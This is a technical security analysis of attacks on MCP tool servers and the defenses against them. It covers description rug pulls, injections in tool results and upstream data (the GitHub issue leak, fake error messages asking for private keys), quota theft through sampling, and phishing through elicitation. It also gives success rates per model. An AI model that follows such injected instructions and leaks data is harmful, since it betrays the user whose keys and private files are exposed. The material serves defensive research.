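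Comparing a server's replies over time is also difficult because honest servers' replies change too. *ProbeID* (2026) ran 18 real servers on an isolated machine and called selected tools three times each with valid inputs to measure how much their replies normally varied. Ten servers gave identical replies every time once formatting differences were removed. A day later, replies from 4 of the 59 tools had changed by more than their normal variation, and three of those tools belonged to a weather server. A behavioral check therefore seems workable for tools such as file access or date arithmetic, where the right answer doesn't change. For weather, news or prices, it needs some other way to tell a new fact from a false one.

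### Scanning from the user's own client

If a server identifies scanners by the name they send, a scanner can send the name of an ordinary host instead. A scanner that runs on the user's machine, as Snyk's does, also connects from the same network address as the host. These measures make it harder for a server to single out the scanner, but the scan and the session are still separate requests, and the server can answer them differently for other reasons.

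If the host checks the exact copy of the tool list that it is about to give to the model, the server can't show a clean copy to the scanner and a poisoned one to the agent. This fully solves the problem of metadata that differs by client, although the scanner may still misjudge the text. The 2026 revision of MCP also forbids tool lists that vary by connection, but a hostile server can break that rule.

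Checking the live tool list does not show how the tools will behave when called. A trial call does not settle this either, because the server may return a different result when the user's agent calls the tool later, even if both calls come from the same program on the same machine.

The research literature appears to contain no documented case of a public server giving different tool metadata to different clients to deceive a scanner. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the large surveys were not designed to find one. Kraishan compared registry records and source code without contacting any servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 live servers but did not compare what different clients received. A survey could request each server's tool list under several client names and compare the responses, but it would have to distinguish deception from legitimate differences,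 such as those caused by account permissions.

### Scanning again at random times

Repeated scans work well against a change that stays in place. If a server's description turns malicious on Tuesday and remains so, Wednesday's scan will receive the new text. A brief change is easier to miss. If a server serves a malicious description for 30 minutes a day and a scanner connects once a day at a random moment, the chance that the scan falls in that window is about 2% (30 of 1,440 minutes).

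If the window recurs every day, the scans will hit it after 48 days on average, and the chance of at least one hit passes 95% after 143 days. If the window occurs only once, the chance remains 2%. These figures assume that the server treats the scanner like any other client during the window.

Padilla's test covered a much shorter period. Padilla requested each server's tool list, waited 30 seconds or called a tool, and then requested the list again. A 30-second wait would catch a change made at one random moment in the day only about once in 2,880 tries, so the test is mainly suited to detecting changes triggered by the connection or the call. Padilla found signs of tool poisoning on 47 of the 414 servers, but this figure combines rug pulls with suspicious descriptions and other signs, and Padilla warns that such counts are estimates.

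A server may also disappear before it can be rescanned. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Many were probably experiments or temporary copies. Padilla notes that a server can reappear at a new address, in which case its earlier scan record may not be linked to the new address.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed an MCP registry for 89 days and found that concentrating scans on the servers that change most covers too few of the descriptions that need another check. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content the reviewer examined and regularly sweeping the whole registry. This also helps address rug pulls, because a developer planning one has good reason to make few changes beforehand.

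### How often honest servers change

Pinning and rescanning both produce alerts when a server changes, so their usefulness depends on how often servers change for ordinary reasons. The broadest evidence is Kraishan's September 2026 census of the whole public MCP registry as it stood in August, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the next.

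Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or remote address. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the server kept its identifiers while its text or destination changed. Most of this was rewording, since 36.4% of the servers had changed their description at some point. The more worrying group is the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host. The protocol has no way to notify existing clients of such a move.

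Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review of the first version was often out of date the same day.

The registry doesn't record tool definitions. The descriptions in the census are short summaries of whole servers, and none of the 72,606 records includes the text that a model reads about each tool. The registry's history therefore can't reveal a rug pull in a tool's description, let alone a change in what the tool does. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with changing servers, tracked individual tools. In the latest versions of the servers it studied, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%.

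Kraishan also found that silent drift is associated with weak security. Among 6,699 servers with both several versions and readable code, those with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so 2.96 times the odds is less than 2.96 times the probability. For example, if 10% of the stable servers had such a finding, their odds would be 1 to 9. The drifting servers' odds would then be about 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, which would make them about two and a half times as likely to have one.

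This comparison does not justify suspecting a server of malice because it has changed. Most findings were of servers that anyone on the network could use without logging in, and the scanner found no tool poisoning. When Kraishan checked a sample of the findings by hand, only 56% were correct. The comparison also does not adjust for a server's age or code size, both of which were associated with more findings elsewhere in the census. Kraishan attributes both the frequent changes and the weaknesses to hasty development, and says that most of the 370 moves to a new host "are surely routine migrations".

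A routine migration and a hostile takeover look the same in the registry. Kraishan recommends that clients store the host address and a hash of the package when the user first approves a server, and ask for approval again if either changes. Hosts change rarely enough that users can tolerate these requests. Asking about every reworded description would interrupt them far more often, nearly always over honest edits.

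### Reading the code of local servers

The identical-observation argument no longer holds when a scanner can read the server's code. Two servers may answer every test in the same way, but if one contains an instruction to behave differently after a certain date, that instruction is already in the code when the scan runs. Rostamzadeh and colleagues claim that any delay before the attack defeats static checks, because these observe only the honest phase. This is true of checks on descriptions but too strong for checks on source code, where the counter that starts the attack is present from the beginning.

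In the test by Zhao and colleagues, AI-Infra-Guard did well on code overall but found only seven of the ten attacks inside a tool's own function, where `postmark-mcp` had its extra line. The test servers contained openly malicious components. But the line in `postmark-mcp` added a recipient to an email, which is normal in an email program, and someone reading the code has to notice that the recipient is wrong.

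The code reviewed also has to be the code that will run. A user who looked up Postmark's repository on GitHub would have read the legitimate program, while npm delivered the altered one. Automatic updates can also replace a program after it has been inspected, so reading the code protects the user only when combined with a fixed version or a stored hash of the package.

Source code is often unavailable. Kraishan could obtain it for only 66.3% of the servers in the registry, mostly because the rest did not link to a usable repository. Even complete code may not show how a server will behave, because a local server can forward requests to a service on the developer's machines and return whatever comes back. The operator of a fully remote server may publish source code, but users cannot directly confirm that the server is running it.

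## Instructions that arrive in tool results and upstream data

A local server can deliver an attack even if a competent reviewer has read its code and stored hashes reveal any change to the code or the tool descriptions, because the text in its results may come from somebody else. For example, a tool that reads web pages returns whatever the page's author wrote. If the page contains instructions and the model follows them, this is an output-borne injection, even though the server has not changed.

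### Why a result cannot be scanned in advance

A tool result depends on the server's program, the arguments of the call, and the state of the outside data at that moment. In symbols,

r = f(a, s_t),

where r is the result, f is the program, a stands for the arguments and s_t for the outside data at time t. A tool description summarizes f, and source code gives f exactly. Neither contains a, which the model writes during the session, or s_t, which other people may change at any time. A scanner could have complete knowledge of f and still be unable to compute r.

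A scan of a tool's results can be correct and still miss instructions that are added later. Suppose a tool lists the open bug reports of a software project. On Monday a scanner calls it and receives eleven harmless reports. On Tuesday a stranger files a twelfth, which contains instructions for AI agents, and on Wednesday the user's agent requests the list and receives all twelve. More frequent scans would make this less likely but not prevent it, since a report can arrive between the last scan and the agent's call. A tool that searches the web doesn't even have a fixed list to rescan.

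Pinning doesn't help either, because a bug tracker is useful only if its results can change. The text the model will read doesn't exist until the server replies, so any filtering of results has to happen then.

### Who writes the injection

Kosman, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, built two demonstrations that differ in who writes the hostile text. The first, described in *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), uses a calculator tool accurately described as adding two numbers. When the agent called it, the tool returned a false error message with a request for the user's private login key. The agent read the key with a file tool from another server and repeated the call with the key included. The calculator then returned the correct sum, so the task appeared to have succeeded.

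The calculator's developer wrote this injection into the program. A description scanner would have had almost nothing to flag, except perhaps the addition tool's extra free-text parameter. Someone reading the code would have found the false error message at once.

The second demonstration removes that chance by using a weather tool whose code sends a date to an outside weather service and returns whatever comes back. The service's operator wrote the false error message and could choose when to send it. The agent again read the key, and this time added it to the date. The tool's description was accurate and its code contained no hostile text, because the injection came from the weather service, which a scan of the server doesn't reach.

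CyberArk's *Is your AI safe?* describes an attack in which the attacker publishes a harmless-looking server whose tools each call a hidden second MCP server and pass on its tainted output. A code reviewer could find the call to the second server, but not the text it will return.

Kosman reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show only that the attacks are possible. In all three arrangements, somebody who runs part of the service is hostile, but an attack doesn't require that. An honest server can relay a web page, bug report, email or database row that an outsider wrote, even when the service it comes from is also run honestly.

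| Author of the injection | What the attacker needs | Tool description | Server's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server's developer | A user who installs the server | Can be accurate | Contains the injection, or a call that fetches it |
| The operator of a service that the server uses | Control of that service | Accurate | Sound |
| A member of the public | A way to post or send text that the tool will read | Accurate | Sound |

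The position in the last row is the easiest to reach. An attacker needs only the user's address to put text in front of an agent that reads email, whereas the developer of `postmark-mcp` had to publish a convincing package and wait for people to install it.

### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or suggested change) on a public repository. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, showed that an attacker could use such an issue to extract data from the owner's private repositories through GitHub's official MCP server.

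Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information. In the attacker's role, they filed an issue on the public repository. The issue, which Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, reproduces, posed as a suggestion for making the project's author better known. In the user's role, they asked Claude Desktop, running the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent then did three things:

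1. It fetched the issues and read the malicious one.
2. It read data from the private repositories.
3. It opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) on the public repository and included the private data.

Anyone could read that pull request. It revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

All three steps used ordinary functions of one legitimate server. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server could reach the private repositories because it works through the user's account. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner state that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching the server. The data left through GitHub itself, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive it, and blocking connections to unknown addresses wouldn't have stopped the leak.

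A metadata scan would have correctly reported no tool poisoning. The tools for reading issues, reading files and opening pull requests were accurately described, and there was no impostor package. Their definitions had not been altered, so pinning would not have caught the attack either. The attacker could also have filed the issue long after the scan.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have refused the pull request. Invariant Labs notes that many users allow calls permanently and stop watching. The company was promoting the security analyzer it had used to find the problem, and it reports no success rate and no real victims. But it published the demonstration repository and the full record of the agent's actions, so others can check how the attack worked.

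### How many tools could take part

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how common the ingredients of such an attack are. (They are a different team from the one that built the 120 malicious servers.) They named the attack MCP Unintended Privacy Disclosure (MCP-UPD). It is "parasitic" because the attacker supplies only text and relies on the victim's own tools: one brings in that text, another reads private data, and a third sends the data out. The attacker doesn't need to know which tools the victim has installed.

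The team collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers in three public directories. A language model read each tool's description and input schema and judged whether the tool could fill one of the three roles, and three reviewers checked the judgments. This produced 5,666 candidates. The team then planted fake secrets where it could, had the coding agent Cursor call the candidates, and examined the logs to see what each tool did. It confirmed 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools collected.

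| Role in the chain | Confirmed tools | Share of all 12,230 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside content | 487 | 4.0% |
| Reads private data | 406 | 3.3% |
| Sends data out | 190 | 1.6% |

The rows add up to more than 1,062 because 19 tools have more than one role. Two of them have all three roles, including one that runs any command it receives.

The confirmed count of 1,062, down from 5,666, is probably too low, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that the team could not readily obtain, and others needed complicated supporting software or failed to run reliably. The drop therefore does not show that four out of five descriptions exaggerated what the tools could do. The count also covers abilities rather than attacks, so it includes file readers that people install to read files.

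To test whether the tools work together as an attack, Zhao, Hou and colleagues built ten chains, mostly from popular servers, and ran each one ten times in Cursor with automatic approval. Their headline result is that nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once. Across all the runs, 36 of 100 succeeded. The most effective chain, made of a web fetcher, a file reader and a Gmail tool, leaked data in eight of its ten runs. The one that always failed combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a catalogue of music collections. The team's explanation is that a model is harder to lead from one tool to the next when the tools' functions have little to do with each other.

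One chain used only a Microsoft 365 server. In three of ten runs, the agent read a hostile email, listed older messages and sent them out. As in the GitHub case, separating the user's servers from each other would not have prevented this.

Leak rates varied widely between models. The team ran the web, file and email chain with several models in up to five applications, using three wordings of the injection. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 runs each. DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75.

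None of these runs included human approval, which could have stopped some of the attacks. The setup is still plausible, because in usage statistics the team cites, about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones let an agent act with full automatic approval.

### How often models follow instructions in results

A larger test compares injections at different stages of a tool call. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 65 everyday tasks, such as finding a national park or summarizing papers, with real tools running over MCP. They altered harmless tools to make 405 attack tools and combined these with six attack goals, such as changing a phone number in a file or ending a running process, to produce 2,000 test cases. The agents also had tools for reading and changing files. For most goals, an attack counted as successful if the harm had occurred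 in the test environment. For the phone number goal, for example, the test checked the number in the file afterwards.

Four of the 12 attack types allow a direct comparison between descriptions and results. The first puts the injection in the tool description. In the second, a malicious tool returns a fake user message, and in the third, it returns a fake error that calls for an extra action. In the fourth, called retrieval injection, the tool is harmless but the file it reads contains the injection, for example among a museum's opening hours. The table gives the attack success rates for five of the models and the average for all ten.

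| Model | Tool description | False user message in result | False error in result | Retrieved data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67% | 47% | 66% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 8% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 66% | 85% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 92% | 65% | 40% |
| Average of all ten | 20% | 46% | 39% | 20% |

On average, the two attacks through a malicious tool's results succeeded about twice as often as the one through its description. A perfect description scanner would have blocked only the less effective route. How much this would help depends on the model. GPT-5 followed about half of the injections in descriptions but almost none in a malicious tool's results, so clean descriptions would have protected it well against a dishonest server. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, so clean descriptions would have protected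 it very little.

The comparison isn't exact because the wording of the injection differed between attack types, so a model may have rejected an injection because of its wording rather than where it appeared.

The retrieval column is the closest to the GitHub case, but it has the weakest data. Every rate in it is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only about 20 cases per model. Five of the ten models never followed an injection in retrieved data, but if each had 20 independent cases, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% (at the 95% level). GPT-5's 30% would be six cases, but it is still a reason not to rely on the 75 clean runs in the chain experiment. The same model resisted every injection in that experiment and followed some of the injections in retrieved data, so a good score on one test doesn't guarantee safety against different wording or a different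 goal.

These models are from 2025 and earlier. Some of the newer models that Shaikh and Montaruli tested had very low overall rates, but those averages mostly reflect attacks in tool descriptions, so they can't show how much newer models have improved against injections in results.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because carrying out an attack also takes skill with tools. GPT-5 fits this pattern poorly. It completed 84% of the users' tasks under attack, among the highest rates, but attacks on it succeeded 37% of the time overall, slightly below average.

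### What descriptions can show about dangerous combinations

The GitHub server's metadata contained no sign of the malicious issue, but its tool list showed that one agent could read private files, read text from strangers that might contain malicious instructions, and publish what it read. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An honest developer normally states all three abilities in the tool descriptions.

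The strongest reply that advocates of scanning have to the evidence above is toxic-flow analysis, a method that Invariant Labs (2025), by then part of Snyk, introduced two months after the GitHub demonstration. A scanner can't read future bug reports, but it can work out in advance what a hostile one would be able to do. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions, none of which has to be malicious by itself, that leads from attacker-controlled instructions to sensitive data and then to a way to send that data out.

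The analysis first assigns properties to each tool, such as how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then builds a graph of the orders in which an agent could use the tools, searches the graph for harmful sequences, and scores them. The method can also use records of what agents did, but the descriptions and configuration are enough for a first result.

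If an agent can use its tools in any order, a complete chain exists whenever at least one tool fills each of the three roles. For an agent with 30 tools, this basic check only requires labelling each tool, even though the analysis in principle has to consider over a billion combinations.

Invariant Labs previewed the method in mcp-scan in July 2025, and Snyk says that mcp-scan's successor, Agent Scan, detects toxic flows. Snyk published an example with two such warnings, one for a possible data leak and one for a possible destructive action. The second kind matters because an attacker can delete files without having a way to send data out.

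*MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that existing MCP security tools, including mcp-scan, judge each tool or call separately and therefore miss attacks that arise from combinations. The criticism is sound for pattern rules, but mcp-scan had offered a preview of toxic-flow analysis for about nine months when the paper appeared.

The method depends on assigning the right properties to each tool. Invariant Labs gives no error rates for this, but the study of 12,230 tools provides a rough guide. When the language model assigned roles from descriptions and schemas, it found 98.0% of the roles that the human reviewers accepted, and the reviewers agreed with 85.5% of the roles it assigned. The agreement may be somewhat inflated because the reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning before deciding. Still, recognizing that a tool reads files seems much easier for a model than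 recognizing a deceptive description, which GPT-4o did badly in the test of AI-Infra-Guard.

### A three-tool example

Suppose that a company's customer-support agent has three tools from three honest servers. Their descriptions are accurate, and a scanner labels them as follows.

| Tool | Reads outsiders' text | Reads private data | Sends text out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Yes | No | No |
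| `find_customer` | No | Yes | No |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |

A scanner that judges each tool separately would find nothing to flag in any of them, but toxic-flow analysis reports the path from `read_ticket` through `find_customer` to `send_email`. This warning means that a ticket with the right instructions could lead the agent to email customer records to a stranger, if the model follows the instructions and nobody stops it. If the company takes `send_email` away from this agent, the reported path disappears.

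The scanner reached this conclusion without recognizing hostile text, so an attacker can't avoid it by rewording the ticket. In the GitHub case, the same reasoning would have identified the danger before anyone had written the issue.

The warning doesn't show that an attack is present. Suppose none of Monday's tickets contain an injection and one of Tuesday's does. The scanner gives the same warning on both days because the metadata is the same, so the warning doesn't change the probability of an attack.

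Nor does the warning indicate how large the risk is. Suppose that the agent reads 200 tickets a day, that one in 10,000 is hostile, and that the model carries out 36% of the attacks, the overall rate in the chain experiment. The expected number of leaks in a year is

200 × 365 × 0.0001 × 0.36 ≈ 2.6.

With a model that carries out only 1% of the attacks, the figure falls to 0.07, or about one leak every 14 years. The scanner gives the same warning for both models.

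Even the lower figure holds only if hostile tickets arrive at a steady, low rate. An attacker who can file tickets freely can keep trying, since filing one takes almost no effort. The formula for trial calls applies to these attempts too: if each has an independent 1% chance of success, about 300 tickets will probably be enough.

The labels can also be wrong or incomplete. A scanner might not label the tutorial's `get_forecast` tool as a source of outside text, because its description doesn't mention the National Weather Service. In Kosman's second demonstration, a weather lookup also sent out the private key, which the agent had put in the date. Any tool that passes free text to another company's machine could leak data this way, even if its description suggests that it only reads. Some hosts also have built-in tools for files or commands, which don't appear in any server's metadata. A scanner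 that examines only the servers may report two parts of a chain and miss the third.

Correct warnings can still be hard to act on. A coding agent that browses the web, reads a private project and runs commands has a complete chain by design, and removing any of these abilities would defeat its purpose. Its user would have to keep the tools and limit how information flows between them. The choice is easier for the support agent, which could draft each reply and let an employee send it.

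## Requests that a server sends to the model or the user

A server can still make requests during a call after tools have been taken away from the agent. MCP's two main features for this are sampling, in which the server asks the client's model to generate text, and elicitation, in which it asks the user for information. Both give the model or the user new text from the server after the scan has finished.

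### How sampling and elicitation work

Sampling lets a server use a language model without its own account with a model provider. For example, a tool that summarizes files can read a file and send the text to the client with an instruction to summarize it. The client's model writes the summary, at the user's expense, and the server uses it to complete the call.

The request contains a list of messages, each with the role "user" or "assistant", a limit on the length of the answer and, optionally, a system prompt. The server writes all of this. The Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) describes the intended sequence:

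1. While handling a call, the server sends the client a sampling request.
2. The host shows the request to the user, who can approve, edit or refuse it.
3. The client passes the approved request to the model.
4. The host shows the user the model's answer, which the user can also approve or edit.
5. The client sends the approved answer to the server.

Steps 2 and 4 are recommendations, not requirements. The specification says that a person "SHOULD", rather than "MUST", always be able to deny a sampling request. It leaves the design of the screens to the host.

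A sampling request can also contain tool definitions, which don't have to match any tool in the server's list. The model may therefore read tool descriptions that a scanner can't get from `tools/list`. When the model calls one of these tools, the server runs it and sends the result in another sampling request, and this can repeat many times.

Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the server sends a message and a schema of the fields it wants, and the client returns the user's answers. In URL mode, the server sends a web address, and the user enters the information on that page. Barbettini and Dawson proposed URL mode for passwords and other credentials, logins to third-party services, and payments, so that this information never passes through the client. Both modes require the user's approval, because the server gets nothing until the user fills in the form or completes the page.

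Elicitation can also make an agent safer. The database company Supabase says in the announcement of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision that it wants its tools to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

### Why the tool list doesn't reveal a request

The server composes the request during a call and can use that call's arguments, so the request doesn't exist when a scanner fetches the tool list. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) also allows a server to send such a request only in response to a tool call, a request for a prompt template or a request to read a resource. A server that follows the rules therefore never includes one with its tool list.

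The tool list also doesn't show whether a server uses these features. The client declares which of them it supports, and a tool definition has no field to indicate that the tool will request input.

A scanner that makes trial calls could provoke a request from a compliant server only if it first declares support for sampling or elicitation, because servers must not send a type of request that the client hasn't declared. A hostile server could also use this declaration, which comes with every call, to distinguish scanners from ordinary hosts.

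Someone who reads a local server's source code can find a sampling prompt written there, but not one that the server downloads during a call.

### What a hostile server can do

MCP's messages have no role for a server, so a server puts its instructions to the model in the "user" role. If the host passes them on unchanged, the model receives the server's words in the same form as the user's. Tool results are easier to tell apart from the user's words because some model providers give them their own role.

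The danger of a sampling request depends on what else the model receives. By default, the model receives only the server's text and none of the user's conversation, so it has no private data to leak. Earlier revisions of MCP let a server request context from all connected servers. The 2026 revision deprecates that option, and a client may ignore it. The risk is greater if the host adds context anyway, gives the model access to the user's tools, or returns the generated text to the main conversation.

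Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested sampling on a widely used coding assistant that it doesn't name. It built a server with a tool for summarizing code and added hidden instructions to the tool's sampling requests. It demonstrated three attacks:

- **Using the victim's quota.** The model wrote a fictional story of about 1,000 words along with the summary. The assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so the user saw only the code summary. The story appeared in the server's log, and the user paid for it.
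- **Changing later replies.** The model included a lasting instruction in its answer, which became part of the conversation. The assistant then answered the user's next question in pirate speak.
- **Calling another tool.** The model also called a tool that wrote a file to the user's disk. The summary mentioned this, but in a place where a user would easily miss it.

These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible on one host. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection for AI systems, gives no success rates and says that other hosts may display the output differently.

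Only the first attack, quota theft, needs sampling. In the second, the server could have put the instruction in its tool result, and the third could start from an ordinary injection in tool output. Quota theft is different because the server's operator receives work that the user has paid for. If each hidden story costs two cents, a user whose agent makes 20 such calls a day loses 40 cents a day, which is easy to overlook, but a server with 1,500 active users obtains $600 worth of generated text a day.

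*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026), an analysis of MCP's design, reports the only measured success rates for injection through sampling. These attacks succeeded in 67.2% of tests, compared with 52.1% for manipulated tool responses. The rate for sampling was 58.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% with GPT-4o and 72.1% with Llama 3.1 70B. All three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The paper doesn't identify the client that handled the sampling requests or describe the context and tools it gave the model, although the results depend heavily on both.

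With elicitation, the attacker deceives a person instead of a model. A server can use a form to ask for a password, although form mode is meant for information that isn't sensitive. In URL mode, it can send the user to an imitation of a familiar login page. The host can check the address, but it can't recognize a stolen password because URL mode protects passwords by keeping what the user types from the client. Neither Unit 42 nor Maloyan and Namiot tested elicitation, so there is no comparable figure for how often users would be deceived.

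### Do hosts mark these messages?

Maloyan and Namiot also examined how three hosts display sampling messages: Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 and the coding assistant Continue 0.9. They report that none of the hosts visually distinguished a server's message from the user's own. They consider the protocol partly responsible because it allows servers to use the "user" role without requiring hosts to show where a message came from.

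It is doubtful that these hosts could receive sampling messages at all, and a host that can't receive them has none to mark. The paper doesn't say that they supported sampling, or how the check was done. In May 2026, none of the three was listed as supporting sampling in the Model Context Protocol's community-maintained *Example Clients*. The list describes later versions than the ones in the paper, so it can't settle the question, but if the earlier versions did support sampling, all three hosts would have had to remove it since.

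The paper wrongly shows the server declaring sampling when it connects. In MCP, the client makes that declaration. The paper concludes that a server could begin sampling without having declared it, but the relevant fact is whether the client supports sampling, which the paper's comparison of hosts omits. Its criticism of the specification is still fair, since even the 2026 revision recommends showing sampling requests to the user but does not require a label that names the server.

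Few clients support sampling or elicitation. Of the 113 clients on the community's list, 17 (15%) were listed as supporting sampling, two of them only partially, and 16 (14%) as supporting elicitation. These are shares of clients, not of users, and developers may not have kept their clients' entries up to date.

Elicitation probably reaches more people than sampling, because several of the best-known coding agents support it. *MCP Clients*, on the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info, compared the documentation of five major clients. The documentation for Claude Code, Cursor and Visual Studio Code mentioned elicitation, but only Visual Studio Code's mentioned sampling. The community's list also names elicitation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Visual Studio Code would therefore be a better test of how hosts mark sampling messages than any of the three hosts in the paper.

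### One exchange before and after July 2026

The July 2026 revision changed how servers send these requests. Previously, a server that needed input sent its own request while the client was waiting for a result. Now the server ends the call with a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

Suppose a user asks an agent to create a database project, and the server wants the user to confirm a monthly charge first.

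| Step | November 2025 revision | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client calls `create_project`. | The client calls `create_project`. |
| 2 | The server keeps the call open and sends a separate `elicitation/create` request. | The server returns a result marked `input_required`, with the `elicitation/create` request inside it. |
| 3 | The user accepts, and the client answers the server's request. | The user accepts, and the client calls `create_project` again with the answer attached. |
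| 4 | The server creates the project and returns the result of the call. | The server creates the project and returns a result marked `complete`. |

In the new version, the server doesn't have to keep a record of the first call. It can put whatever it needs into a string called `requestState`, which the client must return unchanged and must not try to interpret. A proxy may also be unable to read this string, but that matters little because the string only goes back to the server that created it.

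A hostile server could ask for a card number in step 2 instead of a confirmation. Its tool list and the client's first call would be the same as with an honest server. Who can see the request depends on where each observer sits:

| Observer | November 2025 revision | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata scanner | Cannot see it | Cannot see it |
| Runtime proxy | Can see it if the proxy also reads requests that the server starts | Can see it in the reply to the call |
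| Host | Can see it | Can see it |

The new format is simpler for a proxy to handle because the request arrives where a tool result normally would. But the proxy has to support the format. A filter that checks only the ordinary content of results would miss a form or a sampling prompt in the new field. A gateway that checks only message headers would detect only two calls to the same tool.

Sampling and elicitation both use the new format, but the 2026 revision keeps elicitation and deprecates sampling, which will remain in the specification until at least 28 July 2027. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) proposes deprecating sampling because few clients had adopted it since its release in 2024, it is complicated to implement correctly, and servers can call a model provider directly. The proposal also describes sampling as the most security-sensitive of the three features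 it deprecates.

The exposure may continue after that date. Van Gent notes that software using an older revision will still have access to sampling after a later revision removes it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the old form of the request still works between programs that agree on the November 2025 revision or an earlier one.

When a server switches to its own model provider, it can no longer use the user's quota. The host and the proxy can also no longer inspect the prompts, because the server sends them directly to that provider. A file-summary tool, for example, would still receive the file, but the user would have no screen showing what the server does with its contents.

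### How far declarations and consent screens help

The design has two safeguards. A server may use only the features that the client declares, and the host can ask the user before answering a request. The first works well against sampling, because a host with no code for answering sampling requests won't run one, even if a hostile server breaks the rules and sends it. By the community's figures, 96 of the 113 clients lack this code.

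Because the client now declares its capabilities with every request, a host could offer sampling or elicitation only to servers that need it, or only for particular tools. But the declaration can't restrict what a server asks for. If a client declares support for forms, the declaration allows a server to ask the user for a password as well as to confirm a price.

Consent screens are less dependable because they rely on the host's developer. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, from the documentation for the Ruby software kit, explains that once the developer registers a function to handle these requests, the kit answers them and repeats the call automatically. If that function passes a sampling request straight to the model, the user sees nothing. The new format doesn't fix this. In the Python kit, requests in the new format go to the same client functions as before, so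 a host that had no consent screen still has none.

Had Unit 42's coding assistant shown the model's full answer for review, as the specification recommends, the user could have noticed the story. But a careful host may need to show many such screens. If the model uses tools during sampling, it generates text once for each round of tool calls and once more for the final answer. With one screen before and one after each generation, k rounds require

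2(k + 1)

approvals. That is four screens for one round and 12 for five. The server influences k, because it can keep sending new tool results, so a host needs its own limit on the number of rounds. The specification recommends such a limit, along with a limit on the rate of requests.

For elicitation, the deception takes place on the consent screen itself. The host can show which server is making the request and display the full web address, but it often can't verify that the server has a good reason for the request. The protocol also lets a server repeat its request each time the client retries the call. A host can stop this by not retrying after the user declines, and it can block password fields in forms without relying on the user to spot them. It can't run an equivalent check on a web page it has no access to.

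## The case for inspecting traffic at run time

A user whose host shows no consent screens can't add them, but can put a runtime proxy between the client and server. The proxy reads the messages they send each other and can block or alter them. Vendors usually call it a gateway when it handles many servers and controls who may use them.

Scanning misses harmful text that doesn't exist yet or that a server sends only to its victims, but this text must still pass through the proxy to reach the model. The proxy can inspect the tool list that this client is about to receive, the arguments that the model wrote, the result that came back, and any sampling or elicitation request. It reads the result r = f(a, s_t) directly, while a scanner would have to predict it. It is also in place when a trigger fires, whether the trigger is a date, a customer's name or the tenth call. Because the proxy reads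 each message before the model does, blocking a message can still prevent the harm.

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), which announces the security company's own proxy, argues that a scan might find an attack in the first version of a server that a user installs, but not one that arrives with an update. A proxy also works with existing hosts and servers without any changes to them, because it communicates over MCP on both sides. This is a considerable advantage because Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of 12 agent frameworks has a deliberate defense of its own.

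### One attack, step by step

Kosman's second demonstration, in which an outside weather service tricked the agent into sending a private login key in the date field, gives a proxy several chances to intervene. With a proxy in front of the weather server, the sequence would be:

1. The client requests the tool list. The proxy compares the hashes with the approved ones, finds no change and passes the list on.
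2. The model calls the weather tool with a date. The proxy checks the arguments against its policy, and an ordinary date passes.
3. The weather service's false error message, which asks for the key, comes back. The proxy runs it through a detector before the model can read it. If the detector flags the message, the proxy can block it, redact it or ask the user.
4. If the detector misses the message, the agent reads the key and repeats the call with the key included. The proxy checks the arguments again and can still stop the theft.

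The check in step 4 is easier than the one in step 3. Deciding whether an error message is deceptive takes judgment, but a date has a fixed format that a private key doesn't match. The policy has to require that format, because if the tool's schema declares the date simply as text, a key is valid too.

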